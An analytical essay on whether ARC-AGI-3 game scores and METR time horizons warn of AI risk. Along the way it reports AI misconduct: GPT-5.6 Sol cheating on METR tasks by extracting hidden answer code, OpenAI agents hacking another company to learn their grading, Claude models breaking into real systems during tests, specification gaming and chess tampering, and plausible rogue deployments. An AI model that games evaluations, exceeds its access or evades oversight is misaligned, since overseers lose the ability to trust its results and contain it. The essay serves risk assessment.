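Someone who wants reassurance about a model needs to know the most it could do, and a test shows only what it did in one harness. Let s(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h. Its capability, C(m), is the highest score it would reach in any harness that doesn't contain solutions to the games:

C(m) = max over h of s(m, h)

Apart from luck, every result is a lower bound on C(m). No single run can show that a model is unable to play the games, because that would require an upper bound.

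In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on the public games was 13.3%, and before the end of the month Zeng and colleagues had reported more than 95% on the same games with the same model. A developer knows when it is training a better model, which takes a great deal of time and computing power. Turning on two settings takes neither, and people outside the company can do it. A developer that reassesses risk only when it releases a new model would miss the change.

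Tests of real-world tasks also depend on harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, with a harness made for it, but only 6.7% with a general-purpose one. On SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing software bugs, GPT-4's score rose from 2.7% to 28.3% as harnesses improved. Those models are old, but there is no reason to think that time horizons measured today aren't lower bounds too.

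A low score is stronger evidence of inability if capable people have tried hard to raise it. ARC Prize's two 2026 contests attracted 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, according to Faisal, and if a model had stayed near zero through that much effort, it would be reasonable to conclude that it lacked the ability. One run in a minimal harness is much weaker evidence. Inkling 2 Small's 2.55% might reflect a real inability, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% looked similar, and the only way to find out is to test Inkling 2 Small in a harness like Schema or PRO-LONG.

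For a risk assessment, the provider adapter is a better test condition than the standard harness, but it is only a minimum. Companies give their agents tools for running code and keeping files, so assessors should too, and they should also test the strongest publicly available harnesses. A score that is partly due to the software is still relevant to risk, because any harm would come from the model and its software acting together. The standard harness is still useful for tracking the trend from one model to the next.

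To learn how an agent behaves as well as what it can do, assessors need to test it in the harness people will use, with the same instructions and permissions. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) points out that tool descriptions, search results and stored memories may all influence what a model does. A new harness can therefore change an agent's behavior as well as its score, so a developer that replaces one should repeat both the capability and behavior tests before relying on the old results.

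## Whether game scores rise before long autonomous work does

Game scores can serve as a warning only if they rise before the danger arrives. There are no past catastrophes to compare them with, so researchers can instead compare them with how much work agents already do without help. The best-known metric for this is METR's time horizon, which is easy to misread and became much harder to measure during 2026.

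### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, a method that dates from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the times come from professionals with about five years' experience on average, who work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long.

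An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

H is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals H. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve assumes that doubling a task's length always reduces the odds of success by the same proportion, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

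METR also reads an 80% horizon off the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file lists Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 12.0 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.6 and each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. On that curve, the model has an 81% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 40-hour one. A model with a 12-hour horizon can therefore fail at much shorter tasks and complete some much longer ones.

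It also doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the problem, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knew the project would finish sooner.

GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it was predicted to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Whether it succeeded at tasks of roughly that length depended partly on the task. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

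The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. This explanation fits the earlier arithmetic on repairing mistakes.

### The top of the range

METR can only find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time if some tasks are too hard for the agent. According to Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and that human times were measured for just five of those and estimated for the other 26. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 61 hours. METR labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and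 its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the whole set as "now nearly saturated".

Two outsiders have reworked the figures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

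*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) focuses on the times humans take to complete tasks, which METR treats as exact. Errors as large as the typical difference between people could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by 2.3 still leaves more than five hours, so the claim that models could do hours of work in early 2026 doesn't depend on exact human times.

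### A model that cheated

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published the results on 26 June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

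How METR scored those attempts decided the result. Suppose that, in ten runs of some very long tasks, a model succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR throws the cheating runs away, it is three out of six, or 50%. For Sol, the same choice gave these horizons:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
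|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Its usual rule counts a cheating run as a failure even if the model could have done the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five working years.

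The problem extends beyond Sol. According to Metavert, METR studied agents in February and March and judged at least 16% of their apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

METR instead judged Sol's abilities from other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

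Sol's tendency to cheat obscured its ability, which weakens the distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. It would worry more if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Scores and horizons for the same models

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks to its set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons, the length of tasks that models can finish, were doubling roughly every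 3.6 months.

The table shows these horizons next to official ARC-AGI-3 scores in the standard harness. The first three dates are when the companies released the models, and the others are when ARC Prize listed them.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) |
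| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not in METR's data file in October |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | About a working week |

The top three rows show that Opus 4.6 failed at nearly all of the games, which take people who succeed about eight minutes, yet could complete about half of software tasks that took people 90 times as long. The time people need is therefore a poor guide to how hard different kinds of tasks are for a model. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

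The game score also rose more suddenly than the horizon. Between Opus 4.6 and Astra, it grew by a factor of 125, while the horizon grew by a factor of three or four. A steady rise is more useful to a forecaster than a sudden one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes using METR's trend in January to predict the longest horizon at the end of 2026. Her median guess was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought this much too conservative, and a working week is indeed near the top of her range. But the trend had at least given her a rough idea of what to expect. Nobody could have made a similar forecast from the game scores, which stayed below 1% from March to May.

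### Testing an alarm rule

Suppose a regulator had decided in March, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, to sound an alarm once any model's official score in the standard harness passed 10%. Claude Opus 5 would have triggered it on 24 July. With a 50% threshold, GPT-6 Astra would have triggered it in September.

The exact threshold would hardly have mattered, because scores rose in jumps. Any threshold from 8% to 30% would have triggered on the July date, and any from 31% to 62% in September. Even a 1% threshold would not have triggered until 9 July, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

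If the alarm was meant to warn of agents that could do a full day's work, July was too late. METR added Opus 4.6's horizon to its page on 20 February, five months before the 10% alarm. At the 129-day doubling time in METR's data at that point, the longest horizon would have more than doubled while the regulator waited.

If the purpose was to warn of agents that could do a week's work, the 10% rule gave 40 days' notice before Astra. That is too short for a developer that needs six months to put safeguards in place. An earlier model may have reached 10% without anyone measuring it. The 50% rule gave no notice, because Astra was the model that crossed the threshold.

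The 10% alarm might still turn out to be early for month-long tasks (about 160 hours). Two more doublings from Astra's level would take until about April 2027, more than eight months after the alarm.

Nobody has established which of these lengths is dangerous. METR did not think Sol could fully automate AI research in June, so a regulator could argue it was right that the alarm did not go off in the spring. To assess that argument, we need to know what agents could do at the time.

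### What agents could do in February and March

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, just before the release of ARC-AGI-3. METR had access to four AI companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. It also gave agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

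METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. Where they could easily check their progress, such as when speeding up a program or looking for security flaws, they completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, an agent recreates a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could finish some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

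METR also concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

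This counts against the alarm rule more than any time horizon does, because starting a rogue deployment is an early step towards losing control. A developer that had argued from its model's low game score that its agents could do no harm would have relied on a test that missed a danger METR considered plausible. OpenAI agents breached another company's systems in July (IST, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026), before any official score had crossed either threshold.

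METR's results still give the generality view some support. Agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an adversary would do. Those weaknesses helped keep a rogue deployment small, and they look more like the failures that ARC Prize saw in its games than like a lack of programming skill. On this reading, the low scores in March were a sign that agents could not yet cope with opponents and surprises, and the alarm in July was a sign that this limit was disappearing. This hypothesis is reasonable, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test stealth, and its guards and patrols follow fixed rules instead of trying to outthink the player.

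### How the alarm might have sounded sooner

All of this rests on a single sequence of events. Game scores and time horizons both rose during 2026, and which one seems to have risen first depends heavily on the threshold chosen for each. A fair test would need several such rises, with thresholds fixed in advance.

The official record also has gaps. ARC Prize's 9 June listing for Claude Fable 5 has scores on the two static tests but none on ARC-AGI-3. If it would have scored above 10%, the alarm came more than six weeks late only because the model had no official result. Companies' unreleased models are a larger gap. According to Metavert, METR judged that the best of these probably had horizons of 16 hours or more in February and March, but their game scores were unknown. A developer could have tested its own models on the public games and had its alarm months before the public did.

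The standard harness also delayed the alarm. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists a score of 36.1% on the public games for Arcgentica, a harness from the company Symbolica, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Because the score is self-reported and from the public games, it can't be compared directly with the official 0.50%, but it suggests that a model released in February could have passed a 10% threshold with the right software. A rule based on the best score in any reasonable harness might therefore have triggered the alarm in the spring, but that would still have been soon after METR's agents were completing week-long projects.

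Such a rule would also no longer be simple, which was its main attraction. Someone would have to decide which harnesses were general enough to count and search for new ones every few weeks. And if ordinary models can cross the threshold with enough help, a regulator would need to show that an alarm was due to more than a clever harness.

### Strong players with weak judgment

Game scores can also mislead as a warning by overstating what AI systems can do. By September, a reader of the scores might have concluded that AI systems could handle almost any unfamiliar work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks from METR's November evaluations that suggest otherwise. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of them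 useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The contrast with the games probably has to do with feedback. ARC-AGI-3 confirms each success as soon as the player finishes a level, but a model that designs a useless evaluation gets no such signal. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is also harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. In this respect, the games resemble METR's ordinary software tasks.

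That weakens the generality view's argument that a game with no instructions resembles messy work such as sabotage. The November results suggest that missing instructions are only one way that work can be messy. Having to judge whether work is good may be a bigger obstacle, and the games never require it.

Failing these tasks suggests that mastering the games isn't enough for open-ended research, but it doesn't prove that a model lacks general ability. Most people who can win an ARC-AGI-3 game also couldn't design an evaluation that METR's staff would find useful, because that takes expertise as well as judgment.

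Records of real work show the same pattern. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Some forecasters convert ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, into METR-style time horizons. At 80% success, those estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

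Part of this gap is expected, since METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones and it times newcomers. It may therefore count a project as a week's work when regular staff would finish it in a day. Naam's ratios also concern estimates that other people derived from an index, not horizons that METR measured. Even so, a factor of 33 is too large to ignore. It applies to the real-work view as well as to the games, because a test with realistic content can still overstate what agents do in practice.

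Agents with weak judgment can still be useful and dangerous. In early November, according to Newsroom America, METR published a heavily redacted study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. People can supply the judgment and leave agents the parts of the work that can be checked, and this may be enough to speed up the research that could later remove the need for people.

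### Whether the games add anything to other tests

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers often describe this pattern with a general capability factor, a single number for each model, chosen to account for as much of the variation in scores as possible. If game scores only followed that number, they would provide no warning beyond what other benchmarks already provide.

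ARC Prize's results allow a rough check, since they include 19 models, dating from July to November 2026, with scores on both ARC-AGI-2, the harder of the static tests, and ARC-AGI-3. The rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orders. The ARC-AGI-3 figures mix results from the standard harness and from provider adapters, which affects the order somewhat. The three spring models in the earlier table also rank in the same order for games and for time horizons, but with three models that would happen by chance one time in six, and their confidence intervals overlap.

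Much of this agreement may arise because newer models are usually better at everything. The exceptions are more informative, because they show that the games measure something the static puzzles don't. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, at 92.5% against 90.4%, but scored only a quarter as much on the games two weeks earlier. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% on the games, about four times as much as Inkling 2 Small, despite its far lower ARC-AGI-2 score of 61.4%.

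The harder question is whether that extra something predicts long autonomous work. Let G be a model's general capability, S its game score and T its time horizon. A researcher could fit

log T = a + b·G + c·S

to a few dozen models tested in the same harness. If c were clearly above zero, two models of equal general ability would tend to have different horizons when one was better at games. To test for early warning, T would have to be the horizon of the same developer's next model, six months or so later, since a game score that only matched the current horizon would add little. METR's data file covered few of the models that did well on the games when Metavert read it in October, so researchers would first have to measure more horizons.

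### When everyone scores nearly 100%

Such a study would also have to use scores from before models neared the maximum. From September to November, ARC Prize listed six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with ARC-AGI-3 scores between 96.37% and 100%, a difference equivalent to two games out of 55.

A score near the maximum shows that a model can do what the test requires, but not how much more it could do. GPT-6 scored 99.95% when ARC Prize listed it on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% on 17 November. If METR's latest trend held over those 76 days, the longest time horizon grew by about 60%, while the game score rose by 0.05 percentage points, the most it could.

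With several developers' models scoring at the top of the scale, the test can't show which developer is ahead or whether progress is speeding up. A regulator whose threshold was crossed in July would learn nothing more from the next model's score, however different that model was. Scores in the standard harness can still rise, but they increasingly measure how well a model performs without the memory that companies give it in practice.

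METR's tests have the same problem, as the wide intervals for Opus 4.6 showed. But METR reports its results in hours, so it can add longer tasks and continue on the same scale. Changing the tasks can still shift the estimates. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A new set of games starts a new scale, because 20% on ARC-AGI-4 will have no fixed relation to 20% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize could reduce this problem by running older models on the new games and some new models on both sets, to show how much of a fall in scores came from harder games.

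## Whether skill at unseen games bears on loss of control

By December 2026, the best models could win nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game, but to escape human control, a system would also have to act alone for a long time, pursue something people don't want, have an opportunity to do so, and face overseers who fail to stop it. Game scores provide evidence about only some of these conditions.

### From a puzzle to an escape

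| Condition | What an unseen game can test |
|---|---|
| General competence | A good part of it: exploring, working out rules and goals, making short plans |
| Long autonomous action | Little in ARC-AGI-3, more in long games such as Earthborne Rangers |
| An unwanted goal | Something, if the designer builds in a temptation or a misleading cue |
| Opportunity | Nothing, since it depends on where people deploy the system and what they connect it to |
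| Failure of correction | Nothing, unless the game includes someone who tries to stop the player |

Let C, A, G, O and F stand for the five conditions, in the order of the table. The probability that all five hold is

P = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(G | C, A) × P(O | C, A, G) × P(F | C, A, G, O)

As an invented example, suppose an assessor puts these at 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.0004, or one in 2,500. After a perfect game score, the assessor might become certain that the system is competent, which would raise P(C) to 1 and double the risk to one in 1,250. After a convincing low score, the assessor might lower P(C) to 0.01, and the risk would fall to one in 125,000. Giving the system much wider access, so that the probability of an opportunity rises from 0.2 to 0.8, would quadruple the risk without any change in the game score.

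Competence can also affect the other conditions. People give more access to a system that works well, and a system that quickly learns how a restriction works may be harder to stop. If a perfect score also led the assessor to double both the probability of opportunity and the probability of failed correction, the risk would rise eightfold instead of twofold. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are.

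Some of the skill these games require could even make a system easier to control. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of two kinds of control. In one, a system interprets commands sensibly, and in the other, it works out what people intend. They reject control by literal orders alone as unsafe. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to infer an unstated goal, and an assistant needs a similar ability to understand what its user wants. But a system that understands what people want won't necessarily do it.

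A game can test for one kind of unwanted goal. Suppose an agent practises the five-square game only on levels where the door is at the right-hand end. It may learn to head for the right-hand end instead of the door, since both goals earn the same reward on those levels. If it does, it will walk competently to the wrong place when the designer moves the door to the left. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It is easy to detect in a small game, where the designer knows which goals the training failed to distinguish, and much harder in a model trained on millions of tasks.

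An agent's opportunity to cause harm depends mostly on the precautions people take. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions and that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the breach. They think investing more in such controls would do more good than investing more in alignment. They also expect more capable agents to need better controls, so on their view capability still matters as a guide to how strong the controls must be.

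### How strong the evidence is

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of 19 experimental studies on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the reviewers independently rated each study's construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative". If most ratings were "proceed with caution", the study made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its findings.

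They judged six properties weakly plausible: agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a system is scored. The evidence on autonomous replication was speculative, because one study supported it and one opposed it. They judged situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, weakly implausible. Overall, they called loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

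The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 a year later. The ratings are also quite subjective, and all three raters agreed on only 60% of them. By the team's analysis, stricter raters would have rated most of the properties speculative, while more generous ones would have rated agency and strategic deception highly plausible. The team also favoured influential studies, which probably over-represent striking results.

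The 19 included METR's original study of time horizons, the best-known measure of real work. It received "caution" for all three kinds of validity, so even this measure provided only weak evidence of agency.

The same questions can be put to ARC-AGI-3, but the answers depend on what someone claims a high score shows:

| Claim about a high-scoring model | Construct | Content | External | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
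| It can work out unfamiliar systems | Caution | Caution | Caution | Weakly plausible |
| It can act alone for long periods | Caution | Insufficient | Insufficient | Speculative |
| It would evade or resist people | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | Speculative |

Construct validity is uncertain for the claim about unfamiliar systems because better memory or practice on similar games could explain part of a high score. Content validity is limited because the games never give the player false information or make a mistake permanent. External validity has some support because the same models have also improved at other unfamiliar games, but there is little evidence about unfamiliar workplaces. A stricter rater could find that support insufficient and call this claim speculative too.

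The games are too short to support the claim about long periods. They provide no evidence for the claim about resisting people, because nobody in the games is trying to oversee the player.

A low official score would also be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because one of the team's questions is whether the testers used appropriate methods to bring the ability out, and the standard harness often fails to do that.

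### Games that record behaviour

Designers can record how an agent plays as well as whether it wins. An early benchmark that does this is MACHIAVELLI (2023), which has 134 text-based games and 572,000 annotated scenes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained to maximise reward in these games used unethical means to reach their goals. Steering the agents with language models improved both their scores and their conduct.

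The annotations cover 13 kinds of ethical violation and the power an agent gains. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the power score is the sum of four quantities (watts, money, well-being and influence) in each playthrough, averaged across playthroughs. An agent that gained three units of influence and two of money in one playthrough, and one unit of money in another, would score (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. The paper itself contributes a way to steer agents during play.

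MACHIAVELLI shows that training for reward can produce ruthless play when the game rewards ruthlessness. It is weaker evidence of how a language model would act in an office, because a player who gains influence in an adventure story may just be following the plot.

In another well-known study, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) found that some reasoning models, when asked to beat a strong chess program, sometimes tampered with the game instead of trying to win by the rules. Uuk and colleagues rated the study's construct validity as reasonable, although one of the three raters considered it insufficient. They had reservations about the wording of the prompts and how little the researchers had varied it.

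A single game can't show whether a model also cheats at other tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, therefore built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not intend. In one, the model must complete several data-entry tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. According to the prompt, an automatic check only looks for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of the missing article. Every leading model they tested exploited such flaws at least some of the time in most of the settings, so the behaviour isn't confined to chess.

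They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. This training increased cheating rates by 32% to 170%, with by far the largest increases in coding tasks. Training that makes models better at solving problems may therefore also make them more inclined to exploit flaws, so skill and bad behaviour could rise together. But the link isn't fixed, since the two Claude models in the comparison cheated least, and explicit instructions not to exploit the flaws substantially reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

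Measurements of behaviour are less settled than measurements of skill. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, only six directly test an agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, and 34 use simplified, isolated settings. The researchers ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found little agreement between the rankings, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Close agreement was unlikely because the four benchmarks cover different risks, but the result means that a model's good ranking on one is little help in predicting its ranking on another.

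Small changes to a test can also change an agent's behaviour a lot. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing a single tool reduced agents' scheming rate from 59% to 3%. This is another reason to test agents' behaviour in the setup that people will use.

### Astra in its sandbox

When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 with Fox and colleagues' harness, it could run its own code in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the code from other systems. ARC Prize noted that it had observed no evidence of Astra trying to break out. The note doesn't specify how anyone looked for such attempts or how many runs it covers.

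Suppose the clean record covers one run of each of the 25 public games. If Astra tried to break out in a share p of runs, independently, the chance of 25 clean runs would be (1 − p)^25, or about 7% at p = 10%. The record would therefore be fairly good evidence against a rate of 25%, but not against a rate of 5%, which would produce a clean record 28% of the time.

Serious misbehaviour can be much rarer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in 47,000. At that rate, testers would need about 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, but found no others as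 severe.

Astra also had little reason to leave the sandbox. It could win the games from inside, and nothing suggests that it had information about anything useful outside. A test of whether a model would break out has to give it both a reason to leave and a possible way out.

How reassuring clean runs are depends partly on whether the danger comes from rare misbehavior or from consistently unintended goals. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, suggests that the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI could exceed 10% even if every model behaved as intended on the vast majority of inputs. A short test would probably miss the few inputs that cause the danger. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. Testers would be more likely to catch such a system, unless it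 hid its goals during testing.

### Whether it is only play

People bluff at poker and shoot one another in video games without being dishonest or violent elsewhere. A model that cheats at chess might likewise treat the instruction to win as a puzzle in which any method is allowed. If so, its cheating would be poor evidence of how it would behave when real people could get hurt.

One reply is that a model can be wrong about whether it is playing a game. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real systems.

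In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, a game in which the player tries to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its publicly released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

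These cases show that behaviour in a game can matter whatever the player believes, but they don't fully answer the objection. A model that attacks a system because it believes the system is simulated might refuse to attack one it knows is real. The risk would then come from the model's confusion, and better information might reduce it.

Researchers could test this by giving a model the same task and the same forbidden shortcut, described in some runs as a game and in others as real work. If the model took the shortcut equally often in both, its behaviour in games would be a reasonable guide to its behaviour at work. If it took the shortcut only in the game, the objection would be stronger. The researchers would also have to check that the model believed the descriptions, since a model that suspects a test might behave well for that reason alone.

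### Warning levels based on behaviour

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology proposed a scale of warning levels for loss of control. They call it a five-level scale, but it runs from 0 to 5:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or everyday use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
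| 2 | Isolated incidents in everyday use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in everyday use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

They list seven behaviours as indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and drift in a model's behaviour over time. Some require a capability, since a model can't manipulate people without some skill at persuasion, and the entry on drift includes a concern about systems that improve themselves. But a highly capable model that did none of these things would not raise the level.

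A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore not change the warning level. If a model were caught deceiving its testers during the games, that would count as an indication, but by itself it would be enough only for level 1.

A scale based on behaviour can't be used to identify a model that can cause harm but hasn't yet misbehaved. It also separates controlled tests from everyday use, but the incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute fit both categories because they began as tests and reached real organisations.

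### Thresholds that developers use

Developers' safety frameworks are meant to give that earlier warning. They set capability thresholds at which the developer has to respond, for example by strengthening its safeguards. The known examples concern dangerous work. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of Astra's development after finding that the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced the pause on 7 August, almost four weeks before ARC Prize listed Astra's game score.

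Stix and colleagues discuss thresholds that Anthropic and Google DeepMind set for the automation or acceleration of AI research, and Anthropic has since revised its threshold for automated research. None of these thresholds is a game score. The EU's *Code of Practice* lists the ability to learn new tasks as a possible source of risk but sets no threshold for it based on game scores. A developer could use game results, alongside other tests, as evidence about that ability.

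It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed even a threshold based on dangerous work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold based on game scores would be easier to check, but nobody knows which score would indicate danger.

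### When capability carries the argument

Capability evidence matters most when little else supports the claim that a model is safe. In October, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

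The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

If this reasoning is right, the risk estimate is low mostly because models have limited competence and limited ability to act autonomously for long periods, since nobody can show that an unwanted goal or failed correction is improbable. A more capable model could then raise the risk considerably, even if its behaviour and safeguards stayed the same. The same increase in capability would matter far less if the safeguards had been shown to hold against much stronger models.

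The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't refute this claim, because the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can act without people noticing. A high score does undermine any assumption that a model wouldn't know what to do in a situation nobody had prepared it for. Anthropic also acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, as the game scores did between July and September.

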